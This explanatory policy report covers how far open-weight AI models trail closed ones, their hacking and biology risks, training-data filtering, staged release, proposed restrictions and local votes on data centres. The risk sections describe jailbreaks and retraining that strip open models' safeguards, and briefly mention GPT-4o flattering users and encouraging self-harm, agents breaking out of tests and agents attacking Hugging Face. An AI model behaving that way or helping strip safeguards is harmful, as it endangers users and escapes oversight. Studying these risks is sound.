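Epoch AI uses its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by estimating from the pattern of scores how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Models that took different tests can then go on one scale, which Epoch fixed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and this rate converts points into time:

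7 points ÷ 14 points per year = 0.5 years, or six months

Kimi K3 is a good check on the method. It scored 157.3 at its launch in July 2026, against 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model. The 5.2-point gap equals about 4.4 months. The first closed model to beat Kimi K3's score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which launched on March 5, also 4.4 months before Kimi K3.

Epoch AI's published averages look shorter than this conversion implies. It put the gap at 7 points or three months in October 2025, and at 8 points or four months in May 2026. At the current rate, 8 points would be almost seven months. Much of the difference comes from how Epoch treats uncertainty. It looks back to the most recent closed model that was not clearly better than the open one, so near-ties count as catching up. If the open model has to score higher, the average for 2026 rises from four months to six.

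The gap also depends on the skill. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports results from Britain's AI Security Institute. On 70 narrow tests of hacking ability, GLM-5.2's scores were closest to those of a closed model released 4.3 months earlier. The institute put the overall lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, but found it somewhat longer on attacks with many steps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch in October, gives a similar figure. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

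| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026, in Clark | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
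| *How far behind are open models*, May 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, May 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open models trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks, which suggests that their developers tune them more heavily to well-known tests. Epoch also considers this plausible. Three months is therefore probably too short an estimate of the lag in practical work. These figures also leave out closed models that companies have not released, so the best open model is even further behind the best model in existence.

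### How much time can a restriction buy?

If a government keeps a closed model off the market because it is too good at hacking, an open model with similar skill will probably appear once open models catch up. The restriction will then have little effect on determined attackers, so it can delay them only by roughly the time open models lag behind closed ones. Dario Amodei has applied the same reasoning to a slowdown, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

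How long a lead lasts depends on how fast each side is moving:

time until open models catch up = gap ÷ (yearly gain of open models − yearly gain of closed models)

Closed models lead by 7 points and open models gain 14 points a year, so open models would catch up in six months if closed models stopped improving. If closed models instead slowed to 7 points a year, open models would catch up in a year. By comparison, the federal review before release takes 30 days, about a third of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December.

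Open models might not keep up their pace if the leaders slowed, because their developers learn from the leaders. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the output of Claude models, though he considers this far from the whole explanation. Interconnects emphasises training environments, simulated tasks where a model practises and receives rewards. Leading American developers pay very high prices for new environments, and their followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Delaying a closed model's release would give followers less to copy, so it could gain more time than the formula suggests.

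The lag may also lengthen for other reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that limits on renting chips and better defences against distillation could increase the lag to nine months for Chinese models. The developer of GLM has reportedly delayed releases because of a lack of chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days in November suggests that these measures have not yet slowed every developer.

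In a few months, defenders can fix a flaw in a web browser and distribute the update, but replacing the encryption in banks, government offices and industrial equipment usually takes years. In December 2026, following recent advances in code-breaking, US agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American closed models did not have a large lead.

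### Why companies publish weights, and why they might stop

A developer that publishes a model gives away something it could sell, so it needs to gain in another way. Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers and Nvidia sells chips, so all three can profit when other people run free models. A smaller company can win users who would not otherwise try its models. This matters particularly to Chinese developers, because many foreign customers do not want to send them data but may be willing to run a Chinese model themselves.

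Moonshot still earns money from Kimi through paid access and subscriptions. It also gave itself a short head start by putting K3.1 Pro on sale about a week and a half before the planned release of the weights, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The publicity helps with investors too. After Kimi K3's success, Moonshot told investors it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz cites.

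The leading open models used to be American. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* names Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, as the first to approach the frontier. Chinese companies took the lead after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. R1 reasons at length before answering, and it came out four months after OpenAI announced its first model of this kind. Its success encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their models, and by the end of the year Alibaba's Qwen was the leading open family, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic could charge high prices for the best closed models and had little reason to give them away. Meta also changed course, and in April 2026 it offered its Muse Spark model only as a service.

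Chinese companies may also withhold the weights of their best models once they have more to lose. Alibaba has published many smaller Qwen models but withheld the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max, in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026, again without releasing the weights, and claimed it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can use free models to attract developers and charge for its best one. New shareholders may push Moonshot to do the same, and a government could forbid companies from publishing weights. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to spread in repetitive business tasks but thinks their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability.

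If the leading developers stopped releasing model weights, existing copies would remain but soon fall behind. At the current rate, an open model 7 points below the frontier today would be 21 points below it in a year, a lag of 18 months. Open release therefore limits concentrated power only while somebody keeps paying to train new models and releasing their weights.

### Government support for open models

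The Trump administration endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan described them as useful to start-ups, academic researchers and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside supplier. It also argued that the United States should have leading open models of its own because such models could become standards around the world. It let developers decide whether to publish their models and proposed mainly indirect help, such as better access to computing for researchers and start-ups. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build fully open models for science.

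These measures were small compared with the cost of frontier AI, and Chinese companies kept the lead. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the country could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. His argument supports helping American developers in general, including those that release no weights. Amazon's release of Ergo on December 1 did more to advance the plan's original aim, though the best American open model was still about three months behind the best Chinese one.

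American chip controls, including November's rule on remote access, could delay the next Kimi or GLM models. That would give American open models a better chance of catching up, but until they did, users would have fewer good open models.

Other governments also support openness. The European Union's AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not models that pose systemic risk. China's State Council called for a stronger open-source community in its August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy.

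The bills now before Congress could change the American position on open models without mentioning them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applies to developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. An American company that exceeded that threshold would have the same duties whether or not it published the weights. If the commerce secretary found a danger, an emergency order could suspend a closed model everywhere, but could only stop further distribution of an open one.

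## Can openly released models be kept from doing serious harm?

Once a model is openly released, nobody can recall it, so most of the protection has to be in place before release. How much protection a model needs depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do without it.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a new open model is the likely harm it adds beyond what people could already cause without it. A criminal who wants to break into a company's network, for example, could already use a search engine, hire an expert, download an older open model or try to get help from a closed one. A model that repeats dangerous facts from a university library may therefore add very little risk.

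Until about 2024, the usual finding was that openly released models added little risk, because models contained little information that a determined person could not look up. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead. Models have since changed too much for those findings to be a guide. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often surpassed human experts in biology.

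When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

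gpt-oss-120b added almost no risk beyond that of those other open models, which was a reason to release it. But if every developer takes the latest open model as its baseline, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. The table shows this for hacking. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The scores come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

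| Model | Open weights? | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | 78.0% |

In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored just 8 points above GLM-5.2. A month later, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 30 points above GLM-5.2.

It is also hard to judge an open model's risk by comparing it with closed models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes found Kimi K3 weaker than the leading closed models. It never gained full control of its target in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But the institutes had switched off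 the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the whole network attack once in ten tries. A weaker model may therefore be more useful to a criminal if the stronger ones refuse to help.

GLM-5.3's safeguards are much weaker than Claude's, at least by Anthropic's account. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it has privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. However, CAISI, which sells no products,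 also rated GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

An open model's filters and refusals are easy to remove. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open text models that people have retrained to disable safeguards. They think enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make doing so laborious. The most promising way is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

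*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One model learned from all the text. For the others, a program first checked every document against a list of technical terms from biology that might help someone make a weapon. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. The strictest filter removed the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless biology documents in the last phase of training. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing.

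The researchers used questions on related but harmless biology to measure what the models had learned. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right on 46% of the standard questions, so the researchers removed those that other models could guess. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the four options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

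The researchers then retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material they were missing, in 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best such safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of a forbidden subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which a well-meaning user might also do, but the same retraining did not affect the filtered models.

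In absolute terms 10,000 steps is not much, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. The retraining took less than a day on two chips. They expect the expert material to be the real obstacle, because the harmless dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody puts in front of it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences withstood retraining and supplied information together. (If the information is easy to find, of course, the attacker has less need of the model.)

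It is also uncertain whether filtering works on large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering greatly reduced dangerous biological knowledge, and one in which it had no effect on gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish, matter a great deal. It was also unclear whether filtering could remove a skill that is closely tied to a useful one, as hacking is to network defence.

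### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to restrict the hacking ability of a leading open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, by changing its training material. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the hacking material it found in the text for the middle stage of training and in the simulated tasks where the model practised for rewards. It kept general programming in both.

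K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%, as reported in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web gives the predecessor's score as 33%. The improvement over the predecessor was therefore:

without filtering: 90.5 − 33 = 57.5 points

with filtering: 81 − 33 = 48 points

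Filtering removed about a sixth of the gain. This may understate its effect, because a model that already scores 90% has little room to improve. The unfiltered version's odds of success (successes per failure) were about 19 times the predecessor's, and the filtered version's were about 9 times. By either measure, the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

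Filtering achieved much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*, most likely because hacking depends on general skill in programming and in carrying out long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A fact about a virus, by contrast, may appear in only a few documents, so removing them removes the fact. Moonshot also seems to have started filtering later in training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The published scores don't measure how much retraining it would take to restore the lost 9.5 points, which is the most important test for an open model.

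Z.ai, by contrast, added tasks to GLM-5.3's training that rewarded the model for finding flaws. The model's ability to exploit flaws more than doubled, which the company had not intended. A developer may find it easier to avoid giving a model extra practice at hacking than to remove the hacking skills it picks up from ordinary programming.

Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability. This standard judges marginal risk against a baseline that includes closed models, so the level of hacking ability Moonshot considers acceptable rises whenever a closed model improves.

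### Testing and staged release

In a staged release, the developer first offers a model as a service and publishes the weights later. Until the weights are out, it can still withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI update from April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that has had more than 3 million downloads a month.

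Kimi K3 went on sale on July 16, 2026, and its weights were due to be released by July 27. The British and American institutes published their assessment of the model on July 23. So a government body can produce a useful assessment in a week, though this one was preliminary and based its overall estimate of hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Neither institute had the power to delay the release of the weights.

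Tests of an open model must also cover what other people could turn it into. A model's refusals offer little protection if users can train them away, so testers should retrain the model for harm and measure the result. For the same reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers of open models to act at a lower level of dangerous capability than developers of closed models, who can still add safeguards or restrict access later. Z.ai helped write the framework, but it appeared in November, after GLM-5.3, so it is too early to say whether the company would withhold a model because of it.

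Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. By launch, its security work had uncovered 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and only 53 of those flaws were public, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is normal practice. But if each fix takes a week, a project with nine flaws, the average here, needs about two months, so two weeks is enough time to warn people but not to make most of the repairs.

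### Can defenders move fast enough?

Some people would rather prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities than try to prevent it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that do not work. Hugging Face found in July that open models help defenders, and Moonshot points out that more organisations could use them to check old systems that get little attention.

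Anthropic has in effect tried this strategy. In April 2026 it gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which has the same kind of ability. Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months, at the short end of the British institute's estimate of how far open models trail in hacking.

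That is long enough to repair the average project in Z.ai's search, but too short for hospital machines and factory controls that are hard to update. Each new model will also find flaws that the last one missed, so more repairs will be needed with every generation. Defenders benefit most if they get each new model before attackers do, so a defence-first strategy still needs closed models or staged release.

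In biology, defenders can check what people buy. A model can give instructions, but its user still needs materials. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer. Updating the checks at a limited number of suppliers should be quicker than updating millions of computers, but a determined buyer may need only one supplier that skips them. Regulation can also hinder defenders. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that US export rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

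If the screening fails, protecting people against a new disease would take much longer than patching a server, because vaccines take months at best. Filtering is therefore most valuable in biology, where it has worked best and a failure of defence would be hardest to repair. In hacking, filtering has achieved less and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so more of the effort should go into fixing vulnerabilities faster.

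### Misuse and misalignment

Open release makes misuse harder to stop, but its effect on misalignment is more mixed. Outsiders can search an open model for signs of misalignment without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 for misalignment, honesty and several other properties two weeks after Moonshot released the model's weights. Agarwal ran the tests both on Moonshot's service with its filter active and on another company's machines without it. With a closed model, he would have needed the developer's help to remove the filter. But the test without the filter also had the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, so any difference between the two sets of results cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

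Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release makes a loss of control more likely, and they leave that danger out of their framework for now. This is weak reassurance, because agents have only recently become able to break out of a test. Accidents are also a concern, because many products may share a fault in the same open model, and ordinary retraining can weaken a model's safety training. When OpenAI finally noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it controlled the machines they ran on. If strangers had been running an open model, only those strangers or their cloud providers could have stopped the attack.

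Data filtering is unlikely to help much with misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Openness may therefore help researchers discover that a model is misaligned, but it may not give them a way to correct every copy.

### Proposals to restrict open weights

Most American proposals target Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed a broad ban, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Lawfare also describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The White House reportedly preferred bans on particular models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put the companies that make these models on its trade blacklist over distillation. Washington was relying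 instead on limiting government purchases and supporting American open models, while companies such as Anthropic made their own models harder to copy.

Businesses have objected strongly to a ban. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The paper also raises the question of what a ban would cover. An American company might run a Chinese model on its own servers, or improve one and have it hosted in Europe. Exempting altered versions would make a ban easy to evade, but covering them all could affect thousands of harmless products.

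There are also legal obstacles. American courts in the 1990s gave encryption code some protection as speech, although weights are much harder for a person to read than code. The president's emergency sanctions powers do not cover "informational materials", an exception that two courts applied to TikTok in 2020. It is unclear whether weights would qualify.

Export controls on American open models would have different problems. An article in Just Security warns that developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access and still do little about misuse within the United States. Another predicts that other countries would turn to Chinese models instead. Khawam (2026) thinks such controls can work only at the right points (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). One point might be the cloud companies that host the largest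 models, since few users have the hardware to run them. But hosting rules would mainly affect ordinary customers. Tse and colleagues expect the people who misuse the largest open models to be well-resourced, and some will have their own hardware.

The developer's own government is in a better position because it can act before the weights are published. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on advanced AI models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists technical criteria that include training with 10²⁶ FLOP, a size of at least two trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the size threshold with 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot planned to publish by November 4, before the consultation was due to close on November 15. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights but might still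 qualify through its ranking. The draft would exempt online access, so Chinese companies could still sell their best models abroad as a service. If China adopts these rules and refuses many licences, it could do more to stop the spread of powerful open weights than any American import ban.

A more moderate proposal in Tech Policy Press rejects a ban but would require developers of open models to reduce risks to an acceptable level, as developers of closed models should. This would be easier to defend than a rule based on a model's nationality. For open weights, the risk review would have to happen before publication and include attempts to retrain the model for harm. The United States could enforce the requirement against American developers, and perhaps against companies that offer foreign models to American customers, but not against someone who downloads a model from a server abroad.

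## What can towns and counties decide about data centres?

A data centre has to be built in a particular place, unlike a downloaded model, which can run in any country. In the United States, a town, city or county usually decides what a company may build there. These local governments have powers over land, water, noise and taxes.

### Local powers, from zoning to tax breaks

Towns and counties usually decide on zoning first. A zoning code divides a place into districts and lists what owners may build in each, so a developer that wants to use farmland normally has to ask the council to rezone it. The council can refuse or set limits on height, noise and distance from homes. In September 2025, the council of Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a data centre (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Some rural areas have no zoning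 code, so a developer there does not need this permission.

The developer then submits a site plan and applies for building permits. Officials check the design against existing rules on matters such as drainage, road access and fire safety. If the design complies, they generally have to approve it, so they have much less power at this stage than in a rezoning.

Some towns can also use water to set conditions on data centres, particularly if they own the supply. A measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 500,000 gallons a day. A site that the developer AVAIO plans in Pulaski County, Arkansas, would exceed the Kansas limit but not Grove City's, since it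 would need about 200,000 gallons a day in warm weather, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County's Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026). A water limit would not stop a site like the one in Harwood, which has a planned capacity of 280 megawatts but, according to its developer, will use only as much water as two households.

Councils have more bargaining power over tax breaks, because they do not have to grant any. Clarksville, Arkansas, has offered the developer Serverfarm a 65% cut in property tax for 30 years on a $6.6 billion project. The city may also issue up to $55 billion in bonds to finance the land, buildings and equipment. The developer has to repay them, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). A local legislator expects more than 200 permanent jobs, or about one for every $33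 million invested. The village of Perry, Ohio, sets stricter terms, requiring developers that want tax incentives to first post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue.

A development agreement is a contract between the developer and the local authority. It can include terms that a zoning code does not cover, such as payments to the city. Thor Equities, a property developer, has offered Urbana, Ohio, $50 million in stages if the city lets it build.

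If officials have no suitable rules, they can adopt a moratorium, which stops them from accepting or approving applications while they write new rules. Denver adopted a one-year moratorium in May 2026 and Minneapolis a six-month one.

In many places, residents can also collect signatures to force a public vote on a new rule, a council's decision, or whether to remove an official. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners in November, a year after the commission approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta in an emergency vote that skipped the usual three readings.

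### Who controls the electricity?

Higher electricity bills are one of the most common complaints about data centres, but most local authorities have no control over what utilities charge. A utility may have to build power plants and lines for a large new customer, and can spread the cost across all its customers' bills. If the data centre then uses less power than planned, other customers may pay for equipment that nobody needs. State commissions regulate these charges, except where a town or a cooperative owns the utility.

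In July 2025, Ohio's utilities commission approved terms for the utility AEP that require new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. A town council could not have imposed these terms on AEP.

State legislatures can change the terms too. In Arkansas, lawmakers were unhappy that the utility Entergy had added charges to customers' bills to pay for a solar site that will serve a Google data centre and for two other power plants. A bill filed in December would make data centres pay the full cost of their power. Ohio's legislature considered a separate electricity rate for data centres, water rules and a 50% ceiling on local tax abatements, but WYSU's *DeWine* (2026) reports that the talks collapsed over a state tax break. The ceiling would have helped residents who thought their council too generous, but it would also have limited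 what the council could offer in negotiations.

### Durham County's nine-month pause

The commissioners of Durham County, North Carolina, voted four to one for a nine-month moratorium on large data centres. WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* reports that it lasts until May 2027, as does the city of Durham's pause. The county's moratorium exempts data centres under 100,000 square feet that use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators. The one commissioner who voted against it objected to this exemption.

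The exemption favours designs that use less water and produce less pollution, but it does not limit electricity use. At the 2.8 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a rack of 72 GB200 chips draws about 200 kilowatts, so roughly 125 racks would use 25 megawatts. These racks would fit easily in a building smaller than 100,000 square feet.

Commissioner Larissa Williamson acknowledged that the county would struggle to check whether an operator was using more electricity than it had certified, and that it had no power to enforce a limit. The county could perhaps ask for the utility's meter readings in a development agreement, or check the size of the planned grid connection before construction. Checking the connection would be simpler because the county would not have to monitor the site for years.

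Sanford and Lee County, also in North Carolina, changed their development rules instead of adopting a moratorium, which they warned would create a "legal quagmire".

### The votes of November 3, 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia. The industry lost 40 of them. The table groups the results reported in Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

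| Result | Measures | States |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Partial ban, often above a size limit | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Public vote required on some projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees for tax incentives | 1 | Ohio |
| Rezoning, new land use or project terms rejected | 6 | Nevada, Ohio |
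| Advisory vote against data centres | 9 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
| Stricter review of projects rejected | 1 | North Dakota |

Of the 41 measures, 20 banned or paused construction, and nine had no legal force. Four of the six rejections concerned neighbouring plots in Wilmington, Ohio.

The most common size limit was 25 megawatts, about 3% of the Abilene site's capacity. Seven Ohio cities adopted it, by majorities between 61% in Oregon and 80% in Trenton, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Urbana chose 7.5 megawatts. According to law-firm commentary in National Law Review (2026), limits of 20 to 25 megawatts allow what people think of as a normal data centre while keeping out the largest sites. Critics say the limits have no clear technical basis, use outdated figures for average site size and are hard to measure.

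Other reports give a total of 45 measures, a count that The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes to Redbud Consulting, a polling and data firm. The difference probably lies in Maine. Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which draws on Ballotpedia's count, includes four Maine towns: North Berwick, Peru, Wells and Wiscasset. O'Connor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* reports votes in those four and in Brownfield, Eliot, Freedom and Sabattus. Adding the second four to 41 gives 45. The state does not publish results of local questions, so a national count could easily miss some, while Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) collected them from the towns. The matching totals are good evidence but not proof, since the two lists could also differ elsewhere. A third figure, 47, is Ballotpedia's total for the year up to mid-November,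 which includes six earlier measures that also went against the industry.

Sources disagree about whether voters in North Berwick, Maine, approved a ban on data centres. O'Connor reports that 78% voted for a permanent ban, and Ballotpedia also counts a partial ban in Maine as approved. But Budion, in *Several Maine towns approve data center moratoriums on local ballots*, reports that the North Berwick measure failed by 1,698 votes to 738. If Budion is right, the industry lost 39 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures.

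### Harwood, Clarksville and the next votes

Harwood was the one clear exception. Its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The measure would have applied only to future projects, not to the data centre Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor argued that it would also burden other businesses and cost too much for such a small city.

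A councillor told The Straits Times that if the measure had passed, Applied Digital might have tried to take its site out of Harwood, which would have threatened the city's tax revenue. The worry was credible because Fargo, a much larger city, had already tried to annex land that included the site, according to Xataka's *EEUU ha votado en masa contra los centros de datos*. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure and paid for it himself, blamed its defeat on opposition from the mayor and the chamber of commerce and on the wording of the ballot.

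The industry won again on December 1, when about 65% of voters in Clarksville approved the bonds for Serverfarm's project. Only about 1,006 people voted. Construction had already begun, and McCauley (2026) points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that the vote was about financing rather than whether to build. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought the city should have renegotiated. She believed the company's local spending, including $150,000 for the school district, had helped win people over.

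More local votes are scheduled. Hollis, Maine, decides on December 8 whether to adopt a 180-day moratorium on data centres of 2,500 square feet or more, a threshold low enough to include quite small ones. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 on a ban with a 25-megawatt threshold. On January 12, 2027, voters in Coweta County, Georgia, will decide whether to ban data centres and cancel the rezoning for Project Sail, a campus of nine buildings on 829 acres. Organisers there needed 10,971 valid signatures and got 11,065, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*.

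### Do the ballots reflect wider opinion?

Residents rather than councils started most of the November measures. Montminy cites a September count in which 31 of 38 had reached the ballot through petitions. The votes therefore took place mainly where opponents were already organised, so 40 losses out of 41 probably overstates opposition nationwide.

Polls show that most Americans do not want a data centre nearby. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 72% said they would oppose one in their community. The Pew Research Center found that six in ten adults would be uncomfortable with a new one in their area, as Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports. Heatmap, an energy news and data company, found that support for a nearby data centre fell from 43% in September 2025 to 21% about a year later.

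In Ohio, opposition to data centres varied with the question asked. A poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55% of adults opposed data centres in their own communities. In another, by Bowling Green State University, 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Some people who would accept a data centre evidently still want better rules first. The 11 bans on Ohio's local ballots won about 73% of the vote on average, well above the 55% opposition in the first poll.

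### Two failed attempts in Imperial County

In Imperial County, California, a developer went to court against both the county government and the residents who wanted a ban. The dispute began with a proposal for a data centre of nearly one million square feet near the city of Imperial. KPBS's *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* reports that the county's supervisors approved merging land parcels for the project in April 2026. They adopted a moratorium in June, after protests.

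The developer, Sebastian Rucci, challenged the moratorium immediately. A judge ordered the county to stop enforcing it because the supervisors had not shown that data centres were an immediate threat to public health and safety. The supervisors then unanimously adopted a second moratorium, citing more evidence: other pending applications, new federal guidelines on the Colorado River and a court ruling that the project needed an environmental review.

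Meanwhile, five residents had proposed a ballot measure to ban data centres on land outside the county's cities and cancel projects that the county had already approved. Rucci sued the registrar of voters on behalf of a local consultant and several other residents, arguing that the measure went too far. The sponsors withdrew the measure before a court ruled. One of them, Christopher Scurries, said they were working-class residents who could not take the financial risk of the lawsuit.

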